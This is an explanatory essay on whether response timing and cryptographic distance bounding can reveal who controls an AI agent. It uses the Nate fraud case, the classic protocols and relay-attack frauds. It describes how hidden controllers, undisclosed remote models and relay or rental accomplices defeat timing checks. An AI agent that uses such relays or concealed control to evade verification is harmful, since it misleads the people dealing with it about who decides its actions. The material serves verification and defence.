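# Timing and distance bounding as evidence of who controls an AI agent

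## What could a clock reveal about who controls an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or online accounts. It might answer email, fill in order forms or move money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The model often runs separately on an AI company's server, which may be on another continent, and the agent queries it over the internet before each step. So even an ordinary, honest agent can involve two machines and two organisations, but the people who deal with it see only the messages that arrive.

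People who deal with an AI agent may have good reason to ask who or what controls it. Some agents have a hidden controller, meaning a person or model that decides what the agent does without the other party's knowledge. An operator may also promise that a human checks every payment when nobody does. An outsider usually cannot inspect the program, the server or the office, but anyone who receives a message can record its arrival time with almost no effort, which makes timing attractive as evidence.

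Origin, location and control are easy to confuse. Origin is which machine or model produced a message, location is where that machine is, and control is who decided what the message would say. Suppose a catering firm in Leeds runs a buying agent on a rented computer in Frankfurt, and the agent consults a model in Virginia. A wholesaler could prove that the Frankfurt computer sent an order without knowing whether the model or a rival's employee chose the goods. A clock measures only when one message left and when another arrived, so origin, location and control all have to be inferred.

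### Four situations

In the example of the wholesaler and the buying agent, a person may be reading each offer and typing the agent's replies. The account carries the agent's name, and the messages look like an agent's. But that person has to be awake and at work during the exchange, and needs time to read and type.

An undisclosed remote model could also be making the agent's decisions. The operator has told the wholesaler that a certain model runs on the Frankfurt computer, but the computer forwards every question to a different model elsewhere. This detour adds travel time, though perhaps not much. Many honest agents make a similar detour to a model that their operators disclose, so a long wait is not by itself a sign of concealment.

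A person may also have given the agent instructions earlier and gone away. For example, somebody might have told it last night to refuse any price above £900 and to favour one supplier, and now be asleep. If the wholesaler does not know about the instructions, this is fully hidden control, even though nobody intervenes during the exchange. The agent produces every reply itself, at machine speed, so no measurement of reply times, however precise, can rule this situation out.

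In the last situation, the operator falsely claims that a person reviewed an action, and the wholesaler wants to detect the missing review. The wholesaler can use the time between the request reaching the supposed reviewer and the approval, which is sometimes short enough to refute the claim.

### Timing a single reply

Latency is the delay between a cause and its effect, such as the time a message spends in transit. To measure it, the wholesaler's server sends the agent a random number and asks for it back along with the answer to a question. The server records on its own clock when it sends the number and when the reply arrives. The wholesaler is the verifier, the party that sends a challenge, times the reply and draws a conclusion. The agent's side is the prover, the party that answers the challenge and wants the verifier to accept its claim. The number has to be random because a prover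 that could predict it could prepare its reply early and appear faster than it is.

If the reply arrives 240 milliseconds after the wholesaler sends the challenge, the round-trip time is 240 milliseconds. The wholesaler takes both readings from its own clock, so the two sides' clocks don't need to agree. The round-trip time includes both the travel time and the time the agent takes to answer, and the wholesaler, as verifier, sees only the total. The challenge and reply may each have taken 10 milliseconds to travel and the agent 220 to answer, or travel may have taken most of the time and the answer hardly any.

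The wholesaler repeats the exchange and gets 252 milliseconds, then 238, then 410. The agent hasn't changed, but perhaps a router along the way was busy or the model's server was handling other requests. This unpredictable variation in delay between exchanges is called jitter, and it makes it hard to choose a time budget, the longest reply time a verifier accepts. With a budget of 300 milliseconds, the wholesaler would reject the honest agent on the fourth try. A budget of 500 milliseconds would let the agent through, but it would also let through anyone else who could reply within that time.

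### Three inferences from measured time

The firmest inference from timing is a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 2 milliseconds after the query was sent came from at most 300 kilometres away. For a reply that takes 240 milliseconds, the maximum is 36,000 kilometres, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth, since no two points on the surface are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. A slow reply doesn't show that the sender is far away, because a nearby device can delay its answer. The limit applies to the device that answered, and the decision may have been made elsewhere.

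Limits on human speed support another inference. If a coherent 300-word reply to a new question arrives in two seconds, no person composed it in those two seconds. These limits depend on biology and habit, so they are less strict than the speed of light, but for a large enough task the margin is wide. The inference covers only work done within the interval. A person might have written the text beforehand or told the model what to argue. A slow reply doesn't show that a person wrote it, because a program with a long queue could also take five minutes.

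The remaining inference needs many actions instead of one. An agent that posts every thirty minutes, day and night, looks like a program on a schedule. If its activity comes in irregular bursts, thins out for eight hours a day and stops at weekends, it looks more like a person who works and sleeps. Researchers have tried this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These patterns don't prove who is in control, because people also keep schedules, and operators start and stop programs during their own working day.

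Timing evidence can make one explanation of who controls an agent more likely than another, but it doesn't settle which is true. The standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If an agent answers within two seconds 90% of the time when a model works alone, and 3% of the time when a person types the answers, then an answer that fast has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the model.

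To continue with those invented figures, suppose the wholesaler initially believes that one agent in ten has a person typing. An answer within two seconds cuts that suspicion from 10% to about 0.4%. A slower answer is nearly ten times as likely to come from a person as from an honest agent (97 in 100 against 10 in 100), but it raises the suspicion only to about 52%, because honest agents are so much more common to begin with. These results also depend on whether the two invented figures are right for the agent in question. If the people behind it know that somebody is timing them, the figure of 3 in 100 may be badly wrong.

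### The Nate case

A US criminal case already concerns whether people were doing work that a company attributed to AI. On 9 April 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the New York start-up Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate promised that once a customer tapped "buy" in its app, AI would complete the checkout on any shopping website, including picking the size and entering the addresses. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed them by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, filed a civil suit the same day. Its summary of the suit, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert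 Saniger* (2025), puts the money raised at over $42 million.

In this case people typed the agent's outputs, on the scale of a call centre, and there were delays throughout. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger told one early investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, when contractors were entering the orders manually, which would have taken "substantially longer". Malique Morris's article exposing the practice in The Information, a technology news outlet, gives some idea of how much longer. Morris describes the task that Nate spared its customers as a minute or two of data entry on a phone, and reports that the company sometimes placed orders hours after the customer had clicked.

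A customer could therefore have compared the time of the click with the time on the retailer's confirmation for evidence of whether a person or a program had placed the order. If the order reached the shop within 10 seconds, that would have been strong evidence that a person hadn't typed it in. A three-hour delay would have been consistent with a backlog at a call centre, but also with a program that had jammed and needed a restart.

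Investors had more at stake than customers, and they saw a different sample of orders. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would succeed. It also alleges that he gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete those people's later orders by hand. An investor who timed an order would have measured how fast Nate's staff worked when they knew an investor was buying. A fairly quick order was almost as probable with people as with software, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the timing gave very little evidence of which had completed the order. The complaint includes no example of anyone timing one. One investor's employee bought something through the app, got the impression that it worked, and asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied with a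 success rate of 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the shoppers and websites Nate was targeting.

Speed would have been a poor guide to the later period for a different reason. According to the SEC, from the autumn of 2021 Nate completed a significant portion of its orders without manual work, but it used "bots" that could handle only the websites they had been trained on. Saniger had told investors that Nate was far more advanced. A fast order from a bot would have been good evidence that no person had typed it, but not that Nate had the AI its investors thought they were paying for.

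According to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of customer purchases, after which Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. A disaster in the Philippines would not be expected to slow down software on a server in the United States. Anyone who compared Nate's completion times for that month with the news would have had a strong hint about where the work was being done, but outsiders did not have those times.

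Insiders, rather than the delays, brought Nate's manual work to light. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, writes that the disaster caused the whole deception to unravel, but in the SEC's complaint the turning point is the article in The Information. It came out in about June 2022, eight months after the disaster, and left Nate unable to complete its next round of fundraising. The company ceased operations in January 2023. The article based its account of the manual work on two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. It presents the late orders as a consequence of that work and describes no timing test.

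The company had direct evidence all along. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Nate kept an "automation rate dashboard" and that Saniger restricted access to it, calling the figures a trade secret. The SEC cites a message of 11 June 2021 in which an employee confirmed to Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". Either record would have been better evidence for investors than any amount of timing from outside.

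These are still allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in December 2025, and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), calls the matter the first of its kind to head for trial rather than settlement. Both cases were at an early stage when the firm wrote on 11 June 2026. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November 2026. The SEC's suit was further behind because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain.

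Slowness was a clue in Nate's case because Nate was selling speed. Timing reveals less about a service that runs at the pace of conversation, because a person can keep up. One example, also mentioned by PhilSTAR Life, is Presto Automation, which sold AI order-taking to drive-through restaurants. In December 2023, it emerged that workers in the Philippines were completing over 70% of orders.

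## How does timing a reply limit the distance to whoever answers?

Timing replies to find out who is really answering goes back to a chess puzzle. In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how a novice who barely knows the rules could hold their own against two grandmasters at once at postal chess. The novice plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each opponent's moves to the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, and the novice ends up with either one win or two draws. In their survey *Security of Distance-Bounding*, Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues treat this as the first description of a relay attack, in which a middleman passes messages unchanged between two parties so that each believes the middleman is the other. An AI agent that forwards every question to a hidden controller is in much the same position as the novice.

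In *Identification Tokens* (1990), Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt proposed a way for a grandmaster who loses a game to know that the winner personally chose the moves.

### The grandmasters' clocks

Under these rules, two players agree beforehand on a time, say 60 seconds, and each takes exactly that long over every move. A player who sees the right move after ten seconds waits another fifty. Each player starts a stopwatch when they move and stops it when the reply arrives. If it shows anything but the agreed time, the player breaks off the game.

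Suppose the novice is relaying between two grandmasters, Anna and Boris, who sit in different rooms. The agreed time is T in Anna's game and U in Boris's. Anna makes a move. The novice takes a time l1 to carry it to Boris, Boris takes exactly U to reply, and the novice takes l2 to carry the reply back. Anna's stopwatch has been running throughout, so she is satisfied only if

l1 + U + l2 = T.

Anna now thinks for exactly T, and the novice takes l3 to carry her next move to Boris. Boris started his stopwatch when he handed over his reply, so he is satisfied only if

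l2 + T + l3 = U.

Replacing U in Anna's equation with the left-hand side of Boris's gives l1 + l2 + T + l3 + l2 = T. The two Ts cancel, which leaves

l1 + 2·l2 + l3 = 0.

None of these delays can be negative, so they add up to zero only if each is zero, which would require the novice to carry moves between the rooms instantly. Beth and Desmedt's theorem is that at least one grandmaster will notice, because any real relay takes time.

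Suppose Anna's agreed time is 60 seconds and each relay delay is 1 second. To satisfy Anna, the novice must agree on 58 seconds with Boris, because 1 + 58 + 1 = 60. But Anna then takes her full 60 seconds, so Boris's stopwatch shows 1 + 60 + 1 = 62 seconds when he expected 58. Agreeing on 62 seconds with Boris would satisfy him, but Anna would then measure 64. If both games use 60 seconds, both stopwatches show 62. The novice can only change how the excess is divided between the two clocks. The total is always 4 seconds, which is l1 + 2·l2 + l3.

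The test needs precise timing. In this example, Anna and Boris would not notice the relay if each allowed a discrepancy of two seconds. Both grandmasters must also keep to the rules. If one moved early, the novice would have spare seconds in which to hide the relay. A friend in the next room who was in on the scheme and wasn't timing the moves could reply as soon as the novice liked. The theorem therefore protects against a relay between two honest players, but a hidden controller usually cooperates with the relay, as the friend does.

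### Why the messages alone are not enough

Beth and Desmedt also observed that no identification scheme can be secure if it relies only on the messages exchanged, because a relay doesn't alter them. If a bank card responds correctly to a terminal's challenge, the response is still correct after being relayed by radio. The terminal ends up with the same record whether or not there was a relay, so no calculation on that record can reveal one. Avoine and colleagues point out that the person relaying the messages doesn't even have to understand them. Besides the messages, the verifier needs some fact about the physical world and an assumption about physics that nobody can break.

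The delay before a reply limits how far away the responder can be, because an attacker can add delay but cannot make a message arrive sooner than light would have carried it. Other evidence of location is easier to fake. Desmedt's first suggestion was for the prover to sign its own satellite coordinates, which works only if the verifier trusts the prover to report them honestly. Signal strength falls with distance, but an attacker can use an amplifier. An attacker can also change the direction a signal appears to come from by reflecting it or retransmitting it from elsewhere.

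### From time to distance

Timing the whole round trip lets the verifier take both readings from its own clock. Timing a one-way message would require both sides to have accurate, synchronised clocks, and the verifier would have to rely on the prover to report when the challenge arrived. A dishonest prover could report an earlier time to appear closer.

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, write the round-trip time as

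t_m = 2·t_p + t_d,

where t_p is the time a signal takes to travel one way and t_d is the time the prover takes to work out its reply. Subtracting t_d leaves the travel time for both directions, and half of that is the travel time for one. Multiplying by the speed of light, c, gives the distance:

d = c · (t_m − t_d) / 2.

Suppose a reply takes 150 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to arrive and the prover spends 50 of them computing it. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the remaining 100 nanoseconds allow a round trip of 30 metres, which puts the prover 15 metres away. A prover that delays its reply can only appear further away, so this distance is an upper limit, which is why cryptographers call the technique distance bounding.

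The verifier usually starts from the greatest distance it will accept and calculates how long a reply may take. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives this time budget as 2·d_max/c + t_max, where d_max is the greatest permitted distance, c is the speed of light and t_max is the time allowed for processing. For 15 metres and 50 nanoseconds of processing, the budget is 150 nanoseconds.

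All of this assumes that the prover waits for the challenge before it replies. The verifier can force it to wait by sending an unpredictable challenge and requiring a reply that depends on it. Bogner, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, give a short proof that this is enough to catch a distant prover. For example, if the limit is 15 metres and processing time is ignored, the deadline is 100 nanoseconds. A signal takes 60 nanoseconds to travel between the verifier and a device 18 metres away. To meet the deadline, the device's reply must leave no later than 40 nanoseconds after the verifier sends the challenge, which is 20 nanoseconds before the challenge arrives. Any prover beyond the limit would also have to reply before receiving the challenge to meet the deadline, so it can only guess the answer.

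### What slow computing costs

The formula is also vulnerable to error because the verifier can't observe t_d. It subtracts its estimate of the prover's processing time, so any error in that estimate becomes an error in distance. According to Rasmussen and Čapkun's *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, allowing too little processing time makes the distance limit too large to be useful, while allowing too much lets a dishonest prover with faster hardware appear closer than it is. If the verifier allows a millisecond for a calculation that a dishonest prover can do in a tenth of that time, the prover can be 135 kilometres further away than it appears.

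Timing an ordinary cryptographic reply, in which the prover computes a code from the challenge and a secret key, is a poor way to measure distance because the calculation is slow and takes a slightly different time on each occasion. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a smart token that needs 100 milliseconds to compute its answer, with a variation of 0.1%, or 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the error in distance is 15 kilometres, because the measured time covers a round trip. (The survey mistakenly prints 30,000 kilometres, which is how far light travels in the whole 100 milliseconds.) *Distance-bounding protocols* (Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues, 2018) gives a different example with the same error. A one-millisecond calculation, timed by a cheap internal oscillator that can be off by 10%, is uncertain by 0.1 milliseconds, or 15 kilometres either way. With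 a basic crystal oscillator, accurate to one part in ten thousand, the same calculation would be uncertain by only 15 metres.

The timed part of the exchange should involve as little computing as possible, and that computing should take a predictable time. The two classic protocols do the slow cryptography before or after the timed part, leaving only a trivial operation on a single bit, a 0 or a 1, while the clock runs.

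### Brands and Chaum, 1993

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. It has three phases, and only the middle one is timed.

In the setup phase, the prover picks n random bits, m1 to mn, and sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to them. The verifier can't read the bits yet, and the prover can no longer change them.

In the fast phase, the verifier picks a random challenge bit, sends it and starts its clock. The prover immediately combines the challenge with its next secret bit using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ, and sends back the result. For example, if the secret bit is 1 and the challenge is 0, the reply is 1. The verifier stops the clock when the reply arrives. They do this n times, with a new challenge bit and a new secret bit each time.

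In the verification phase, the prover reveals the bits it committed to and digitally signs a record of all the challenges it received and the replies it sent. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that every reply matches the committed bits, and that every round finished within the time budget.

The commitment is meant to prevent distance fraud, in which a dishonest prover acts alone from a distance. Without it, the prover could send any bit before the challenge arrived and later invent a secret bit to fit. The commitment fixes the secret bit beforehand, so the correct replies to a 0 and a 1 always differ, and the distant prover has to choose between them before it sees the challenge. It has a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly in each round and a (1/2)^n chance of passing all n rounds.

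The signature guards against mafia fraud, a relay attack in which the distant prover is honest and doesn't know that anyone is using it. The attacker close to the verifier has to answer before the real prover could. It can guess each reply, with an even chance of being right, or question the real prover in advance with guessed challenges. In the second case, one wrong guess ruins the attempt, because the prover will sign a challenge that the verifier never sent. Either way, the chance of success is again (1/2)^n.

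### Hancke and Kuhn, 2005

Twelve years later, Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn wanted a protocol for contactless cards and tags, which draw their power from the reader and have very little computing capacity. Such a card may need several milliseconds to compute a cryptographic function, but distance bounding can tolerate variations of only tens of nanoseconds. They moved all the cryptography to the beginning and removed the final signature.

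The prover and verifier share a secret key. In the slow phase, each sends the other a nonce, a number that neither will use again. Both feed the key and the nonces into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They get the same 2n bits and split them into two lists of n bits, R0 and R1. The prover's nonce stops an attacker from running the prover twice with the same inputs and collecting both lists.

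In the fast phase, the verifier sends one random bit per round. The prover replies with the next bit of R0 if it receives a 0, or the next bit of R1 if it receives a 1, and discards the other bit at the same moment. For example, if R0 begins 1001, R1 begins 0111, and the verifier sends 0, 1, 0, 0, the prover replies 1, 1, 0, 1, taking the second bit from R1 and the others from R0.

In the last step, the verifier compares the replies with what it expected and checks the times. It already has both lists, so it needs no more messages.

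Without a signature, an attacker who relays between the verifier and an honest prover can still pass a round after guessing the challenge wrong. The attacker sends the prover a guessed challenge in advance. Half the time the guess matches the verifier's challenge, and the attacker already holds the correct reply. The other half of the time the prover has discarded the correct bit, but the attacker can guess it and will be right in half of those cases. The attacker's chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in each round and (3/4)^n over n rounds.

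A dishonest prover acting alone from a distance has the same chance for a different reason. It knows both lists, and in about half of the rounds they contain the same bit, so it can safely reply before the challenge arrives. In the other half it has to guess. Avoine and colleagues note that this figure assumes the prover computes its lists once. A prover with time to compute several versions and keep the most favourable one does better.

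The chances of success look like this, with the figures for 32 rounds alongside:

| Attack | Brands–Chaum | With n = 32 | Hancke–Kuhn | With n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay to an honest, distant prover (mafia fraud) | (1/2)^n | 1 in 4.3 billion | (3/4)^n | 1 in 10,000 |
| Distant, dishonest prover acting alone (distance fraud) | (1/2)^n | 1 in 4.3 billion | (3/4)^n | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stranger who guesses, with no access to the prover | has to forge the signature | depends on its length | (1/2)^n | 1 in 4.3 billion |

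Over n rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a stranger who guesses every bit succeeds with probability (1/2)^n, but the attacks that distance bounding exists to stop succeed with probability (3/4)^n. The difference is large at 32 rounds, but more rounds make up for it. Hancke–Kuhn needs 78 rounds to do as well as Brands–Chaum does with 32. Bogner and colleagues calculate that it needs 193 to bring the chance below 2^−80, a common standard in cryptography, while (1/2)^n reaches that level at 80 rounds.

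The extra rounds help on a noisy channel because they let the verifier tolerate some errors. In the original Brands–Chaum protocol, one bit garbled in transit makes an honest prover fail. Hancke and Kuhn's verifier can accept a session if at least k of the n replies are correct, and Kuhn and colleagues give formulas for the resulting rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Suppose that noise flips 1% of replies. A verifier that requires all 32 replies to be correct will reject an honest prover 27% of the time. If it allows two errors, it rejects an honest prover only 0.4% of the time, but the chance that a relay gets through rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150, so the designer needs more rounds to bring that chance back down.

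These chances also give likelihood ratios, and better ones than a commercial service could get by timing a chatbot. On a clean channel, a nearby prover always passes 32 rounds of Hancke–Kuhn and a relay passes one time in 10,000, so a pass is 10,000 times as probable if the prover is nearby as if a relay is answering. These numbers come from counting coin flips, so they don't depend on anyone's habits, unlike the guess that a person types quickly enough only 3% of the time.

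### The channel matters as much as the protocol

The mathematics above assumes that a bit leaves, arrives and gets its answer in an instant. Real radio links send bits slowly, bundle them into packets and add error correction, and each of these gives an attacker some time to recover. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, in *So Near and Yet So Far*, examined these losses in wireless networks and found that several published distance-bounding protocols were vulnerable because of them. They proposed four principles for the channel that carries the timed bits:

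1. Use a medium in which signals travel as close as possible to the speed of light in a vacuum.
2. Send a single bit at a time, in a format that lets the recipient react as soon as it arrives.
3. Make the signal that represents the bit as short as possible.
4. Design the protocol to cope with a substantial number of wrong bits.

The first principle rules out sound, because an attacker can carry the message by radio for most of the way and make it arrive far too early. Ultrasound does let cheap electronics measure distances very finely, since it is about a million times slower than light. The principle also counts against wires and optical fibre, which carry signals more slowly than air does. In one test over a short wire, a signal moved at slightly less than half the speed of light.

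The second principle explains why both classic protocols use many rounds of one bit each instead of one round with a long number. A 32-bit challenge sent in one message is less secure than 32 separate one-bit challenges because, as Clulow and colleagues show, a dishonest prover can gain time without guessing the whole message. By guessing one bit, it has an even chance of gaining up to two bit periods, which makes the verifier measure a shorter distance than the true one. Headers, checksums and error correction let it gain even more time, because a dishonest device doesn't have to wait for them as an honest one does.

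Signals need to be short because radio waves travel a long way in the time it takes to send one bit. At 300 kilobits per second, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as faster than most contactless-card protocols, one bit is a kilometre long. Clulow and colleagues give the example of a small wireless sensor whose bits are 7.8 kilometres long and whose radio reaches only 300 metres. A normal receiver uses most or all of a bit to distinguish 0 from 1, so an attacker whose receiver can do so sooner could distort the measured distance by many times the sensor's range. Very short pulses give an attacker less time to exploit. The fourth principle is needed because these pulses carry less energy and are easier to misread, and conventional error correction isn't available.

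Engineers have come close to these conditions. In 2007, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch built a version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol for the metal contacts of a payment card. According to Kuhn and colleagues, it had a round-trip time of 25 nanoseconds, which limits the distance to 3.75 metres. Rasmussen and Čapkun built a radio prototype that answers in less than a nanosecond. They argue that even XOR or a list lookup is too slow by radio, because the prover first has to decode the incoming signal, which typically takes at least 50 nanoseconds. Their prover reflects the signal back without first decoding it, and sends its own secret bit by choosing between two frequencies for the reflection. A cheat who could process signals instantly would appear about 15 centimetres closer than they are.

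Products that use ordinary card communication limit the distance much less tightly. The MIFARE contactless cards that Kuhn and colleagues tested include a proximity check, but the challenge and reply travel in normal packets. The card's stated maximum reply time is 1.7 milliseconds, and it actually takes 1.6. With 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds of slack, the slides put the uncertainty at 15 kilometres, which is 4,000 times the limit that Drimer and Murdoch reached. The check would still detect a slow relay, but not one with well-designed equipment.

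Avoine and colleagues report a growing view that nobody can fully satisfy the four principles in practice, and suggest using them to find a channel's weaknesses rather than as strict conditions. That seems right, and it applies even more outside radio, because a message sent to an AI agent over the internet travels in packets and waits in queues, which breaks the second principle before the agent does anything.

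### What a pass proves

Suppose the prover passes every round, on a good channel, with enough rounds to make luck negligible. A reply from beyond the limit can't depend on the challenge and still arrive in time, but these replies did both. So something able to answer correctly was within the radius when the verifier sent its challenges. This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, but physics supports it better than almost anything else an outsider can learn about a remote machine.

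Timing a reply limits the distance to something able to answer, which need not be the device the verifier has in mind. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol assumes the prover has no accomplice closer to the verifier. Clulow and colleagues exclude that case because a dishonest prover can always give its keys to somebody nearby. The result is also evidence only for the verifier. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the verifier knows both lists and could write a perfect transcript by itself, so a wholesaler who ran the test couldn't use it to convince a court that didn't already trust the wholesaler.

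Timing a reply is much weaker evidence of distance without a secret key. *Position Based Quantum Cryptography*, in ERCIM News, reports that researchers at the University of California in Los Angeles proved in 2009 that position alone cannot serve as a credential in classical (non-quantum) cryptography if colluding opponents control all of the space around the honest parties. The opponents can surround the claimed position and imitate someone standing there. Distance bounding avoids this problem by also requiring a key, so it locates the key.

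The main limitation for an AI agent is that timing bounds the distance to the device that answers, which may not be what makes the agent's decisions. Suppose the wholesaler puts a small verifier in the Frankfurt data centre, and a chip in the buying agent's computer holds the key. Passing the test at 15 metres is excellent evidence that the chip is in the building, but the chip only looks up bits in a list and has no part in choosing the goods.

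Beth and Desmedt timed chess moves, which came closer to testing control because choosing the move was the work they cared about. Brands, Chaum, Hancke and Kuhn got more precise distance limits by timing replies that required no thinking. A verifier could ask the agent for a decision instead of a bit, but it would then have to allow time for deciding. If it allows two seconds and can't tell how much of that time the agent needs, the distance limit is 300,000 kilometres, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth.

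## How have relays and accomplices defeated distance checks?

A distance check locates a device that can answer. An attacker can defeat it by getting the right answers to the verifier in time, and the known methods differ mainly in who helps. The helper may be an honest person unaware of the attack or a willing owner of the key. Cryptographers designed distance bounding to protect honest people, but the operator of an agent with a hidden controller is more like the willing owner.

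### Five frauds

Distance fraud, which Brands and Chaum's commitment guards against, is the work of a dishonest prover who is alone and far away.

The term "mafia fraud" comes from a claim by Adi Shamir, who co-designed an identification protocol for passports and credit cards. The New York Times quoted him as saying that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still could not pose as him. *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) responded with a hypothetical attack. A customer pays for a meal in a gang-owned restaurant while a gang member chooses a diamond at a jeweller's. A secret radio link carries the jeweller's questions to the customer's card and the card's answers back. The customer and the jeweller are both honest, but the jeweller believes that the customer is standing in the shop.

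In terrorist fraud, the distant prover cooperates with the attacker. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (1991), Bengio, Brassard and colleagues imagine someone answering a customs officer's questions by radio so that a friend can enter the country under their name. Later definitions add that the prover keeps the long-term key, so the friend can't repeat the fraud alone. Bogner and colleagues keep this condition in their 2026 framework because the fraud would be trivial if the prover could hand over the key.

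In rental fraud, the owner of a secret key rents it to an accomplice, so no radio link is needed. In an example from Desmedt and his co-authors, Brigitte can't get a visa, so Alice rents her the secret number that serves as Alice's passport. Border officials then believe that Alice is abroad, which gives her an alibi for a crime at home. Brigitte could also commit a crime as Alice, so Desmedt and his co-authors compare the deal to Russian roulette. Bengio and colleagues point out that locking the number inside a tamper-proof card doesn't help, because Alice can rent out the card. A distance check at the border would correctly show that the key is there, so it wouldn't detect the fraud.

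Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues defined the newest of the five attacks, distance hijacking, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (2012). In this attack, a distant, dishonest prover exploits an honest prover close to the verifier. In their example, an attacker with a stolen smartcard sits in a van outside a secure building. The verifier measures the distance to an unsuspecting employee's device inside and attributes the result to the stolen card.

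| Fraud | Who is honest, besides the verifier | Who is near the verifier | What the verifier wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | Nobody | Nobody involved | The prover is near |
| Mafia fraud | The distant prover | The attacker | The honest prover is near |
| Terrorist fraud | Nobody | An accomplice without the long-term key | The prover is near |
| Rental fraud | Nobody | The borrower, with the owner's key or device | The owner is the one answering |
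| Distance hijacking | A nearby prover | That honest prover, unaware of the fraud | The dishonest prover is near |

### Relays against honest owners

The best-known demonstrations are all mafia fraud, and none required breaking any cryptography. According to Avoine and colleagues, Gerhard Hancke was the first to demonstrate one against a contactless card. The reader accepted a card that was out of its range, over a radio link that worked at up to about 50 metres. Used on an office door, the attack would let a stranger in while the pass was still in an employee's pocket.

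Drimer and Murdoch, who built the fast payment-card check in 2007, also demonstrated the attack it was meant to stop. They attacked Chip and PIN, the British system in which a customer inserts a card and types a code. The customer approves a small payment on a fake terminal and unknowingly pays for an expensive item in another shop. The PIN does not prevent this, because the customer types it willingly.

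In 2011 Francillon, Danev and Čapkun tested ten car models, from eight manufacturers, that unlock when the key is nearby. They could open the cars and drive them off while the key was up to 50 metres away. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) puts the cost of the relay equipment at between $100 and $1,000. The manufacturers had treated a reply from the key as proof that the key was close. Distance bounding replaces that assumption with a measurement.

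Electric cars have the same weakness when they pay for their own electricity. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (2025) describes a relay that bills one driver's charging to another driver's car. The car signs a random challenge from the charging station, but the signature doesn't identify the station, so it is valid at any of them. Timing could in principle reveal the relay, but charging equipment varies so much that a reliable threshold is hard to set. The paper instead proposes adding the station operator's identity to the challenge, so that the car can refuse to sign if the identity doesn't match the station it is connected to. This fix adds little overhead and needs no clock, but it works only if the car performs the check honestly.

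Distance hijacking exposed a weakness in the protocols themselves. Until 2012, researchers generally considered a protocol secure if it resisted distance, mafia and terrorist fraud. Cremers and colleagues examined 19 published protocols and found hijacking attacks on ten, only two of which had been reported before. The ten included all three versions of Brands and Chaum's protocol and the one behind Rasmussen and Čapkun's sub-nanosecond radio, so very fast hardware did not prevent the attack. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol resisted hijacking when it ran alone, because its timed replies depend on a key that the honest prover shares with the verifier, but it could still fail if another distance-bounding protocol ran in the same place.

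The repair is small and adds no messages to the protocol. The prover ties its identity to the timed replies or to the commitment it makes beforehand. Still, the episode shows that calling a protocol "secure" can mislead, since protocols passed every test on the list for years while remaining vulnerable to an attack that was not on it. The attack also matters for AI agents, because a data centre is full of other people's honest machines.

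### Who holds the clock?

All five definitions assume the verifier is honest. That was reasonable in Brands and Chaum's original plan, which, according to Rasmussen and Čapkun, was meant to let a customer's smartcard check that it was talking to a genuine cash machine close by. The card did the timing, and the customer stood to lose money in a relay.

In 2015 researchers demonstrated relays against contactless payment cards that follow EMV, the standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. In 2016 Mastercard added a check called the Relay Resistance Protocol. Boureanu, Chen and Ivey describe its steps in *Provable-Security Model for Strong Proximity-based Attacks*. The shop's terminal sends the card a random number and starts timing. The card replies with its own random number and the time the exchange should take. If the reply is too slow, the terminal should treat it as a possible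 relay and drop the transaction. The card later signs its number and the expected time, so a middleman can't substitute a longer one.

Chothia, Boureanu and Chen (2019), in *Making contactless EMV robust against rogue readers colluding with relay attackers*, objected that the terminal has no incentive to enforce the time limit, because it exists to take payments and relayed payments count too. The bank that issued the card gets no proof that the terminal checked the time, so it can't distinguish a terminal that did from one that skipped the check or works with the attacker.

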